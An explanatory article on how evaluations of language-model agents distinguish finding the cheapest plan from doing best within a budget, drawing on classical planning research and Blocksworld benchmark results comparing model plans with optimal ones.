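# Cost-optimal planning and budget-constrained performance in the evaluation of language-model agents

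## What is the difference between the cheapest route and the best result within a budget?

Cost-optimal planning means reaching a stated goal through the actions with the lowest possible total cost. Budget-constrained performance is the best result an agent achieves without spending more than a fixed amount. Both ideas come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs work out sequences of actions, and both now appear in tests of agents built on large language models. People call both "efficiency", but an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

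### Agents, tool calls and costs

A large language model is a program that produces text in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. On its own, a model reads a question and writes an answer. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, usually by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool call is one use of an external function, such as a web search, a calculation or a database lookup. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent retrieves relevant material from memory, decides what to do next, uses a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it has a solution. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making agent tests cheaper to run, gives the example of a software task, where the steps might be reading files, running commands and changing approach when something fails.

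An agent's trajectory is the sequence of actions it takes in one attempt at a task. Two trajectories can reach the same correct answer, one in three steps and the other in thirty, but the longer one costs more.

Part of that cost comes from the text the model generates. Yang and colleagues approximate the cost of a plain answer as αN, where N is the number of tokens generated and α is the cost per token. For an agent, they add terms for tools, memory and retries, each of which is zero if the agent doesn't use that component. The text also becomes more expensive, because what the model writes at one step becomes part of its input at the next.

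Tools can have their own prices. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mentions live market feeds and high-resolution satellite imagery as resources for which a provider may charge by the call. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "internal budget" a model spends on its own reasoning from the "external budget" its actions commit in the outside world, which may include time or warehouse stock as well as money. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) attaches invented prices to the tools in a travel-planning test. A tool that turns a traveller's transport preferences into a label, for example, costs 20.06 units a call.

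### The two targets in symbols

Let π stand for a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and let c(a) be the cost of action a. The total cost is the sum

C(π) = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ).

Cost-optimal planning is then the problem

minimise C(π), subject to π reaching the goal.

For budget-constrained performance, let V(π) be the value of the result and B the budget. The problem becomes

maximise V(π), subject to C(π) ≤ B.

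Finding the cheapest route means reaching a fixed goal at the lowest cost. An agent that stops short of the goal has no valid answer, however little it spent, and the agents that reach it are compared only on cost. When the task is to find the best result within a budget, the user sets a spending limit instead. Agents that exceed the limit are ruled out, the rest are compared only on the quality of their results, and unspent money earns no credit. Both problems differ from satisficing planning, which means finding any plan that reaches the goal, whatever it costs. Qian and colleagues complain that most evaluations of agents focus only on whether the agent completes the task.

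The distinction between these two problems predates language models. In *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, Domshlak and Mirkis (2015) define classical planning as the search for a plan that reaches one of several equally good goal states at the lowest total action cost, and "oversubscription planning" as the search for a plan that achieves the most valuable subset of goals within a fixed cost limit. Katz, Keyder and colleagues make the same distinction in almost the same terms in *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions*.

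The second kind of problem, finding the best result within a budget, arose from practical needs. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) points out that NASA often has more goals than it has time and resources to pursue, for instance when planning observations for the Hubble telescope or experiments for a Mars rover. Planning programs of the day expected one complete goal and reported failure unless they could achieve all of it. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) also describes this limitation, explaining that conventional classical planning treats the goal as a hard constraint, which a plan either meets or does not. If a telescope has more requests than observing hours, a search for the cheapest plan that serves them all will fail, so the planner needs to choose which ones to serve.

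Qian and colleagues distinguish these two goals for language-model agents. They define "budget awareness" as "maximizing performance under a fixed budget", whereas cost-optimality "requires reaching the goal with the minimum possible cost". They count a benchmark as testing cost-optimal planning only if it explicitly assesses agents on cost-optimality. In keeping with this definition, their own prompt sets no spending limit. It tells the agent to find the path with the lowest total cost and warns that only the total cost of its tool calls on reaching the goal will count.

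"Budget-constrained performance" is a clearer label than "budget awareness", which other researchers use for something else. Lin and colleagues use "budget awareness" to mean an agent's ability to estimate, partway through a task, how much more it will need to spend and whether it can still finish. An agent could forecast this well and still produce mediocre results within its budget.

Liu and colleagues turn the budget target into a scoring rule. An outside judge rates the final answer's quality from 0 to 1, and the rule multiplies this rating by 1 if the agent stayed within the budget and by 0 if it did not. A perfect answer that costs one cent too much therefore scores zero, while a perfect answer at half the budget scores the same as one that used all of it. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) similarly asks the agent to answer as correctly as possible within two limits, one on tool calls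 and one on the tokens the model writes. Every successful tool call counts as one unit, so the agent never has to choose between a cheap tool and an expensive one.

Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction, proposing to judge efficiency by comparing either results at a fixed cost or costs at a similar level of results. The second comparison is looser than cost-optimal planning because it can show that one agent is cheaper than another, but both may still cost several times what the task requires.

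### Three routes to one goal

Suppose an agent has to find a company's revenue for last year and can get the same correct figure by three routes. It can run three web searches at 10 units each, for a total of 30. It can search official filings for 15 and then download a document for 30, for a total of 45. Or it can make a single call to a premium database for 80.

| Budget | Routes within the budget | Outcome of a budget test | Cheapest route |
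|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30, 45 and 80 | All three routes pass | 30 |
| 50 | 30 and 45 | Two routes pass, and the route at 80 fails | 30 |
| 25 | None | Only partial results remain to compare | 30 |

With a budget of 100 units, an agent that goes straight to the premium database gets the same mark as one that compares prices and chooses the web searches. The limit is so generous that the test becomes one of satisficing planning. A budget of 50 rules out the most expensive choice, but an agent that takes the 45-unit route still passes, even though that route costs 50% more than the cheapest one.

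With a budget of 25, no agent can finish the task. An agent can make two web searches for 20 and report what it has learned, or search the filings for 15 and stop there. Every agent scores zero if only the exact figure counts, but if the evaluator gives credit for partial answers, the test can still rank agents by how much they found within the budget.

The cost-optimal answer is 30 in every row because the first problem does not include B. A user with 25 units cannot afford even the cheapest route.

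Knowing that figure also lets an evaluator measure how much an agent overspent. The reference minimum is the lowest cost against which an evaluation compares the agent's spending, here 30. The cost gap is the agent's total cost minus the reference minimum, so it is 15 for the filings route and 50 for the database. Attainment is the reference minimum divided by what a successful agent spent: 1 for the web searches, about 0.67 for the filings and about 0.38 for the database. A stricter measure, the exact match rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent's sequence of tool calls is identical to the cheapest one. The filings route and the database both count as misses by that measure, although the database wastes more than three times as much.

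### Adding up the bill afterwards

Much of the published cost data comes from evaluations that set neither target. The evaluator runs the agent without any instruction about cost, scores its work and then reports what the run consumed. Lin and colleagues observe that researchers mostly measure the cost of agents this way today.

The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that *EarlyEval* draws on, records the measured dollar cost of running recent models through the same agent software on five benchmarks. A single run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, even though it is among the cheaper benchmarks per task. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that watch for events over long periods, tracks tokens and dollars for each task whenever the agent reports its usage.

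Such records can show large differences that pass rates hide. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the ten leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agents' success rates are too close to separate statistically, but the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among the four agents that they could price at list rates.

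The figures do not show that the agent at $0.44 is better at economising, because none of the agents was asked to economise. Those that spent more might be able to spend less if asked. The bill also depends on factors that have little to do with planning. Dong and colleagues found that when different models run inside the same scaffold (the software that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls), differences in cost per accepted run mostly reflect token prices and the wordiness of the model rather than ability. If a provider halved its token prices, the token bill would halve even if the agent took exactly the same actions. Token prices alone do not reliably predict the bill either, since the cheapest agent per run in the Terminal-Bench comparison used the model with the highest price per token.

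A low cost may also mean that the agent gave up early. Reporting dollars per verified success alongside dollars per attempt, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends, accounts for this. An agent that spends $1.00 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2.00 per success, while one that spends $1.50 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $1.67. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that a fair comparison holds the tasks, model versions, tool permissions, run limits and prices fixed. These practices make cost measurements more trustworthy, but they don't establish the least the job could cost, so $1.67 might be close to that minimum or several times higher.

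To test whether an agent can economise, an evaluator has to tell it that cost matters and compare its spending with a baseline. For example, the evaluator could run the same agent twice on the same tasks, once with an instruction to minimise cost and once without. If spending fell and the success rate held steady, that would be evidence that the agent can save when asked. If the minimum possible cost were known, the evaluator could also measure how much more the agent could have saved. Reporting costs after the fact only indicates what an agent is likely to cost someone who uses it as is, which many buyers may reasonably want to know.

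### What it means for someone choosing an agent

Liu and colleagues describe a financial analyst who uses an agent to monitor hundreds of stocks a day, with a strict spending limit for each one. Web search costs almost nothing but returns noisy results and may need several attempts. A database of official filings is moderately priced, but its results depend on how the query is worded. Premium data is accurate, but one call can use up most of the budget. Moving from a cheap tool or model to a more expensive one is called escalation, and an agent that escalates too early may have nothing left for the remaining questions about that stock. Because there is always more evidence to gather, the analyst needs to know how good the agent's findings are when it spends close to the limit, more than whether it could have saved a few cents.

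A company that looks up the same kind of revenue figure 10,000 times a day is in a different position. It knows exactly what a finished job looks like, and any overspending is repeated with each lookup. An agent that always takes the route at 45 instead of the one at 30 wastes 150,000 units a day, yet it would pass every test with a budget of 50. The analyst could make the opposite mistake by choosing an agent for its record of finding the cheapest routes. That record comes from tasks the agent could finish, so it is little help in predicting which evidence the agent would buy when it can't afford all of it.

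## When do the two targets reward different behaviour?

An agent that planned without mistakes in a predictable environment could find the lowest-cost plan by solving the budget problem repeatedly with different limits. This method often doesn't work in practice because agents make planning mistakes and their actions sometimes fail.

### Finding the minimum by varying the budget

Let V(B) be the highest value that any plan can achieve at a total cost of at most B. Let C(q) be the lowest cost of any plan that achieves a value of at least q.

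Domshlak and Mirkis use a small delivery problem in which a truck can drive from its starting point to a second location, where two packages are waiting, and from there to a third. Every drive, loading or unloading costs 1 unit, and each package delivered to the third location is worth 1 point. Delivering one package takes four actions: drive, load, drive, unload. Delivering both takes six, because the packages share the two drives. V(B) is therefore 0 for budgets below 4, 1 for a budget of 4 or 5, and 2 for a budget of 6 or more, while C(1) is 4 and C(2) is 6.

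In a deterministic world, where every action has a single known effect, C(q) is always the smallest B for which V(B) ≥ q. A budget of exactly C(q) covers the plan that reaches q at that cost, so V(B) is at least q. Any smaller budget covers no plan that reaches q, so V(B) is below q. An evaluator with a perfect optimiser could therefore find C(q) by raising the budget one unit at a time until V(B) was at least q.

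Some planning programs find the lowest-cost plan by searching under a series of decreasing cost limits. The program in *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (Abdulaziz, 2021) starts with a generous limit and lowers it each time it finds a plan. If no plan costs less than the last one found, that one is optimal. But a failed search proves this only if it rules out every possible plan under the limit, including long ones, since two steps at 1 unit each cost less than a single step at 3. Abdulaziz therefore calculates a plan length beyond which extra steps can never lower the cost, and the program considers all plans up to that length. It proved the minimum cost for a number of test problems, including some for which a widely used method could not.

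### Why this doesn't work for an imperfect agent

A language-model agent gives no such guarantee. If it fails with a budget of 29, there may be no plan within that budget, or the agent may have missed one. The lowest budget at which it succeeds is therefore only an upper limit on C(q). The agent might also succeed with 40 and fail with 50, even though any plan that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. If its behaviour varies from run to run, more attempts may produce a lucky success at a lower budget, so the apparent minimum depends partly on the number of attempts.

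The lowest successful budget is also a poor guide to what the agent would spend if it had to find the minimum itself. In the company revenue example, the three routes cost 30, 45 and 80 units. An agent that always picks the most expensive route within its budget would spend 80 with a budget of 100, 45 with a budget of 50 and 30 with a budget of 30. An evaluator who lowered the budget step by step would find the true minimum, even though the agent never tries to save anything. The same agent would spend 80 if it were asked for the cheapest route with no budget limit.

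A test at a single budget can't detect unnecessary actions, because unspent budget earns no credit and plans with equally good results get the same score. With a budget of 5, for example, the delivery truck could load both packages but deliver only one. That plan costs 5 and gets the same score as loading and delivering just one package, which costs 4.

*Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs*, by Eiter, Faber and colleagues, uses a well-known puzzle in which the plan most people think of first is wasteful. Four people must cross a bridge at night with one lamp, and they need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross. At most two can cross at once, at the slower person's pace, and someone has to bring the lamp back. If the fastest person escorts each of the others, the crossing takes 19 minutes. It takes 17 if the two fastest cross first, one of them returns with the lamp, the two slowest cross together,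 and the other fast walker goes back for the one left behind. The paper calls any plan within the limit "admissible" and only a lowest-cost plan "optimal", so with a limit of 20 minutes both plans are admissible but only the 17-minute plan is optimal.

A planner can also apply a second criterion, such as choosing the plan with the fewest steps among the lowest-cost plans. An evaluator could break ties in a budget test similarly, by preferring the lower cost among equally good results. This would penalise the truck's wasted loading, but the test still wouldn't be one of cost-optimal planning. Quality would still come first, so an agent would be right to use 40 more units to gain one extra point.

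### When the budget doesn't cover the whole goal

Even a perfect planner may need a completely different plan when it can't afford the whole goal. Say an agent has to collect ten figures, which it can buy separately for 10 units each or together through a subscription for 80. The subscription is the cheapest way to get all ten. With a budget of 50, the agent can't afford the subscription, so it should buy five figures separately.

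Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, study what to do when someone imposes a budget on an existing plan. The planner may only delete actions, leaving the rest in their original order, and aims to keep as much value as possible. This restriction makes sense when people have already committed to the plan's actions and their order. In the subscription example, however, deleting actions leaves either an unaffordable purchase or nothing, while a new plan would deliver half the figures.

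### Trading value against cost

A third approach sets neither a fixed goal nor a fixed budget. The evaluator chooses a number λ, the amount of value that one unit of cost is worth, and asks for the plan that maximises

value − λ × cost.

With λ at 0.5, for example, an agent should spend another 10 units only if the result improves by more than 5 points. Three options show that changing λ doesn't produce the best plan for every budget, even though this rule seems to combine the two targets.

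| Option | Cost | Value | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Best for budgets of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 10 to 49 |
| Middle | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 50 to 79 |
| Expensive | 80 | 90 | 74 | 58 | 50 | 80 or more |

The middle option beats the cheap one only if 70 − 50λ > 60 − 10λ, or λ < 0.25. It beats the expensive one only if 70 − 50λ > 90 − 80λ, or λ above about 0.67. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so as λ rises, the best choice switches directly from the expensive option to the cheap one at λ = 3/7, or about 0.43.

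But the middle option is the best choice for any budget from 50 to 79 units. A cost-optimal planner would also choose it for any target value above 60 and up to 70, because it reaches that value with the fewest units. Someone with a budget of 60 who adjusts λ to control an agent's use of units will get either the option at 10, which scores ten points lower than the middle option, or the one at 80, which exceeds the budget.

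This is because the middle option is worse value than a mixture of the other two. A mixture with an average cost of 50 per task earns about 77 points per task, while the middle option earns only 70. An agent can use the mixture if the budget covers many tasks together. With 350 units for seven such tasks, an agent that takes the middle option every time earns 490 points. If it takes the expensive option four times and the cheap one three times, it spends the same 350 and earns 540. The middle option is best only when each task has its own limit, so an evaluator needs to say whether the agent can carry unspent budget from one task to the next.

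### How automated planning separates these problems

Planning researchers also call the trade-off between value and cost "net-benefit planning", which means maximising value minus cost. It is the λ formulation with value and cost in the same unit, so λ equals 1. In *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (2004), van den Briel and colleagues described a range of problems in which a planner need not achieve every goal, and concentrated on one they called "PSP Net Benefit". In the same year, Smith named the budget problem "oversubscription planning".

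Domshlak and Mirkis sort the main variants by asking whether value and cost are each a strict condition or something to improve.

| | The plan must reach a fixed goal | The planner seeks the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| **The planner seeks the lowest cost** | Cost-optimal planning | Net-benefit planning |
| **The plan must stay within a budget** | Cost-bounded planning | Oversubscription planning |

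Cost-bounded planning means finding any plan that reaches the goal within the cost limit. Many pass-or-fail tests with a budget are of this kind because their results don't vary in quality. For example, an agent with a budget of 50 units to produce one exact figure either produces it or fails.

Smith argued that oversubscription problems need their own methods because the cost of one goal often depends on which others the planner chooses. In his example, a Mars rover needs 4 units of energy to drive to a rock, 3 to take a sample there and 1 to take a picture. A rover with exactly 8 units can take both the sample and the picture because it drives to the rock only once. Estimating each goal separately would count the drive twice, giving 7 units for the sample and 5 for the picture, and would suggest that the rover can manage only one of them.

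He built a simplified map of the problem, found the tour that collects the most prizes on a fixed amount of fuel, and used that tour to guide the planner. In preliminary tests on simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks, the resulting plans were typically 10% to 30% better than those of "greedy" methods, which repeatedly take whatever looks best at the moment. The advantage was largest when the worthwhile rocks were widely scattered, and it disappeared when the rover had plenty of energy.

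Net-benefit planning is much closer to cost-optimal planning. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009), Keyder and Geffner proved that any net-benefit problem can be turned into a search for the cheapest plan. A "soft goal" is one that earns value but that the planner may skip. Their method adds a compulsory closing step for each soft goal, which has zero cost if the plan has achieved the goal and a cost equal to the goal's value if it has not. The plan with the lowest total cost is then also the plan that maximises value minus cost in the original problem.

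The rover shows why. Suppose the sample is worth 10 and the picture 4.

| Plan | Real cost | Value | Value minus cost | Fees for skipped goals | Real cost plus fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Sample only | 7 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Picture only | 5 | 4 | −1 | 10 | 15 |
| Both | 8 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

In every row, the last column is 14 minus the net benefit, where 14 is the total value of the soft goals, so the plan with the lowest total always has the highest net benefit. Keyder and Geffner also tested the conversion on problems from a 2008 planning competition. The best ordinary cost-optimal planner solved 78 of the 180 converted problems, while the winner of the net-benefit contest had solved 71 of the originals. Among planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best, an ordinary one running on converted problems found the best plan in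 almost 90% of 110 cases.

The trick doesn't carry over directly to a budget. If the rover has only 7 units of energy, it can't do both jobs, and its best plan is to take the sample. The fee of 4 for skipping the picture counts when comparing plans but uses no energy, so the planner can't add it to a plan's energy use and check the total against the limit. Domshlak and Mirkis point out that cost-optimal, net-benefit and cost-bounded planning all reduce to finding one shortest path through a network of states, while oversubscription planning does not appear to. It requires finding the lowest-cost route to every state that has some value, discarding the states whose routes exceed the budget, and picking the most valuable of the rest.

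Later work brought the methods closer together. Katz and colleagues converted oversubscription problems into problems with two cost functions and no values. *A\* Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning* (Katz and Keyder, 2022) used this conversion to show that A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, can solve them optimally. The budget problem still differs from the net-benefit problem because it needs the second cost function.

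The difference remains even when goals don't affect one another, as Katz and Mirkis proved in *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning*. A net-benefit planner can decide on each goal separately, pursuing it if it is worth more than it costs. With a budget, spending on one goal leaves less for the others. For example, suppose one goal costs 6 and is worth 9, and two others cost 5 and are worth 7 each. A net-benefit planner would pursue all three. With a budget of 10, the best choice is the two smaller goals, which are worth 14 together. An agent that starts with the first goal, which has both the highest value and the highest value per unit of cost, ends up with 9 points and 4 units of budget it can't use. Katz and Mirkis showed that this budgeted problem is equivalent to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity.

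### When an attempt may fail

So far, the result of every action has been certain. Now suppose an agent can complete a task in two ways. The first costs 10 units and works half the time, and the agent can try it only once. The second costs 40 units and always works.

If the agent makes the cheap attempt first and uses the sure method only if that fails, it spends 10 units half the time and 50 the other half, for an expected cost of 30. Going straight to the sure method costs 40. An agent that minimises expected cost should therefore make the cheap attempt first.

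| Budget | Chance of success, cheap attempt first | Chance of success, sure method only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 39 | 50% | 0% |
| 40 to 49 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 or more | 100% | 100% |

With a hard budget of 40 units, the same choice is a mistake. If the 10-unit attempt fails, the agent has 30 units left, too few for the sure method, so it succeeds only half the time. It could have succeeded every time by using the sure method, which takes all 40 units, at the start.

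This also means that C(q) can't be derived from V(B), even for a perfect optimiser. Raising the budget step by step would show that the agent needs a budget of 40 units to be certain of success, but the lowest expected cost of certain success is 30. Again, the result depends largely on whether the limit applies to each task. A company with 400,000 units for 10,000 such tasks can try the cheap attempt first on every task and expect to spend about 300,000.

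*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates the same conflict with a journey to work, where the cost is time. Driving has the lowest average, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which happens one day in ten. The train gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes 99% of the time, but in principle it can be delayed forever. Cycling always takes 45 minutes, so it is safe for someone who must never take more than an hour. The plan with the lowest average that still respects the one-hour limit is to go to the station, wait through up to two delays, and go home for the bicycle after a third. It averages about 37 minutes and never takes longer than 58.

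The two targets also require an agent to track different information. To minimise expected cost, it needs only its current situation. Once the cheap attempt has failed, the sure method costs 40 and is the only way forward, however much the agent has already spent. To do as well as possible within a limit, the agent may also need to track how much of the budget is left. Randour and colleagues add the running total to every state, so that "at the station after 5 minutes" and "at the station after 20 minutes" become different states. An agent that loses track of its spending is likely to make bad decisions near a hard limit, though it can still choose well when minimising expected cost.

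### When a failure is final

The expected cost of 30 holds only if the agent can always fall back on the sure method. But an agent might do something it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file it needs or locking itself out of an account. Planning researchers use the term "dead end" for a state from which the agent can't reach the goal.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) explain in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* why an agent can't choose a strategy by minimising expected cost when every available strategy risks a dead end. In the standard theory, an agent that never reaches the goal accumulates cost forever, so even a tiny chance of a dead end makes the expected cost infinite. All the strategies then have the same infinite expected cost, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

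One of their remedies is to set a finite penalty D for failure and let the agent give up whenever continuing would cost at least that much. They compare this to missing a concert, where the most one can lose is the price of the ticket. Suppose that in the earlier example, a failed low-cost attempt now makes the task impossible. Including the penalty, the expected cost of that attempt is 10 + D/2, compared with 40 for the sure method and D for giving up immediately. The option with the lowest expected cost therefore depends on the penalty the evaluator chooses. If D is below 20, the agent should give up immediately. Between 20 and 60 it should try the low-cost attempt, and above 60 it should use the sure method.

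Their other remedy is for cases like climbing Mount Everest, where no finite penalty seems right. The agent first maximises its chance of success and considers cost only to choose between strategies that are equally likely to succeed. Kolobov and colleagues proved that the two remedies select the same strategies once the penalty is high enough. They know of no principled way to calculate a high enough penalty in advance, though they say it is usually easy to guess one.

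Criteria that put success first differ in how they count the cost of failed runs. Kolobov and colleagues average cost only over the runs that reach the goal, as does Teichteil-Königsbuch in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* proposes a criterion that also includes failed runs. According to *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026), this criterion counts the cost of a failed run until success becomes impossible, and then lets the agent stop.

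Counting failed runs can change which of two agents has the lower average cost. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time, but one spends 10 units when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, while the other always spends 15. The first agent has the lower average cost over successful runs (10 against 15) but the higher average cost over all runs (19 against 15). Attainment also leaves out failed runs, so an evaluator who reports it should also give the success rate and the cost of failures.

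## How close do language models come to the cheapest plan when everything is known?

Overspending is easiest to measure when the starting situation, the available actions, the cost of each action and the goal are all known in advance. Nothing the agent discovers along the way can then change the minimum cost. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux describe the most popular problem of this kind in planning research since the 1960s. A table holds towers of labelled blocks, and the planner must rearrange them into a target arrangement. Each move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block. If every move costs 1, the cheapest plan is the one with the fewest moves.

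### Why a shortest plan is hard to find

Putting every block on the table and then building the target towers from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem that has a solution. Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that a program can write out this plan almost instantly, and that the plan takes at most two moves per block. They also proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so a method that found one quickly for every problem would also give quick methods for many hard problems in scheduling, routing and logic.

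The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call "deadlocks". Suppose block A sits on B and block C sits on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A can't go to its final place because C covers D, and C can't go to its final place because A covers B. One of them has to wait on the table, so the shortest plan takes three moves even though only two blocks are out of place. In general, the length of a shortest plan is

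number of misplaced blocks + number of temporary moves to the table,

where a block is misplaced if it or anything beneath it has to move.

With a single deadlock, it makes no difference which of its blocks is moved to the table. A large problem can contain many overlapping deadlocks, and moving one block may break several of them at once. The planner then has to find the smallest set of blocks to move that breaks them all, which is the NP-hard part. Problems without deadlocks are easy. Gupta and Nau describe a short program that moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and they prove that it always finds a shortest plan for these problems.

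Ambite and Knoblock (2001), in *Planning by Rewriting*, note that the difficulty in Blocksworld is mainly in finding the best plan rather than in finding any plan. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*, call such problems "Easy-to-Solve, Hard-to-Optimise". A model could solve all of them and still use many more moves than necessary.

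### What it costs to clear the table first

Gupta and Nau's program never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves, even when there are deadlocks, because it leaves well-placed blocks alone and moves the others at most twice. Putting every block on the table first and then rebuilding can take more than twice the minimum. If a tower of ten blocks is correct except that the top block belongs on the table, the shortest plan is one move, but this method takes nine moves to unstack the tower and eight to rebuild it, or 17 in total.

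Clearing the table first does much better on random problems, because few blocks start in the right place and most have to move anyway. In their *Blocks World* experiments, Ambite and Knoblock cite earlier tests in which this method took about 1.22 times the minimum on average, an attainment of about 0.82. A model that always cleared the table would therefore look fairly efficient on random problems but extremely inefficient where most towers can stay as they are.

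The minimum can still be found for many individual problems, even when finding it is NP-hard in general. NP-hardness rules out only a fast method that works for every problem, and only if P ≠ NP. Slaney and Thiébaux's specialised program finds shortest Blocksworld plans and works well with up to about 150 blocks.

### How competitions score plan cost

Research groups compare general-purpose planning programs at the International Planning Competition, which has separate tracks for satisficing and optimal planning. In 2011, 27 planners entered the main satisficing track and 12 entered the optimal one. In an optimal track, a planner has to return a cheapest plan, so the organisers can simply count the problems it solves. The usual score in a satisficing track also takes cost into account. For each problem, a planner earns

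cost of the best known plan ÷ cost of the planner's own plan,

or zero if it finds no plan. The organisers add up the scores over all problems.

This ratio resembles attainment, but the best known plan may not be the cheapest possible. If the best known plan costs 30, it scores 1, but that score should be 0.8 if someone later finds a plan that costs 24. The total also combines how many problems a planner solves with how close its plans come to the best known cost. On 100 problems, a planner that solves all of them at 1.25 times the best known cost scores 80, and so does one that solves only 80 but matches the best known cost each time. To tell which planner wastes less, an evaluator needs to look at the solved problems separately.

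### From small puzzles to long plans

PlanBench (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models on such problems, includes a task that gives each action a cost and asks for the cheapest plan. The problems were small. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). ACPBench Hard, from 2025, divides planning into smaller open-ended questions. Some bear on cost, such as choosing a next action that brings the goal closer or removing unnecessary actions from a plan, but a model can answer them without writing a complete cheapest plan.

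Corrêa and colleagues used much larger problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, such as puzzles, deliveries and elevator control. Each model had one attempt per task, and a separate program checked whether its plan worked. The competing planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

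| Model or planner | Tasks solved, normal names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none. Newer models than these have since come out, so the best result today is probably higher.

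These totals measure satisficing planning. Any valid plan counted in full, and the prompt asked for a valid plan without mentioning length. Corrêa and colleagues show how long the models' plans were, but they don't compare those lengths with the minimum or with the lengths of the planners' plans for the same tasks. They add that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

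A few details suggest that the models' plans were often longer than necessary. In its written reasoning for Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt from scratch, even when it could have kept part of a tower. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one elevator task. LAMA solved all 45 elevator tasks with plans of at most 1,438 steps, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 steps longer than it had to be.

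### Comparing a model's plans with the true minimum

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured this kind of waste directly. They used Blocksworld problems whose minimum cost follows from a formula. In most of them, a few target blocks lie in different towers, and the planner has to stack them in a given order. Moving a block takes two steps, one to lift it and one to put it down, and each step costs 1. The cheapest plan puts every block that covers a target on the table, leaves the bottom target where it is and stacks the other targets on top of it. If no tower holds more than one target, the minimum is

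2 × (blocks covering the targets) + 2 × (targets − 1).

One of the smallest problems has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Moving a block takes two steps, so clearing those ten blocks and then moving block 3 takes at least 22 steps. A planner that first put every block on the table would need 90 steps: 88 to take down the 44 blocks that aren't already there, and two to place block 3. To find the 22-step plan, a model has to work out which blocks are in the way and leave the other towers alone. The problem gives the positions as a shuffled list of facts such as "block 34 is on block 3", so the model also has to reconstruct the towers.

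Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules, one solved example and the problem. They compared its plans with those of LAMA, which looks for good plans without guaranteeing the cheapest, under a limit of 60 seconds per problem. The four sets of problems become harder in different ways:

- **High Towers** has one target among 12 towers, which grow from about 10 to almost 1,000 blocks high.
- **Harvest** has one target in every tower, with 4 to 207 towers.
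- **Grand Challenge** increases the number of towers, their height and the number of targets together.
- **Interleaved Harvest** has two targets in every tower, with up to 100 towers.

| Problem set | Problems | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: cheapest plans | LAMA: valid plans | LAMA: cheapest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
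| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **174** | **61** | **43** | **24** | **15** |

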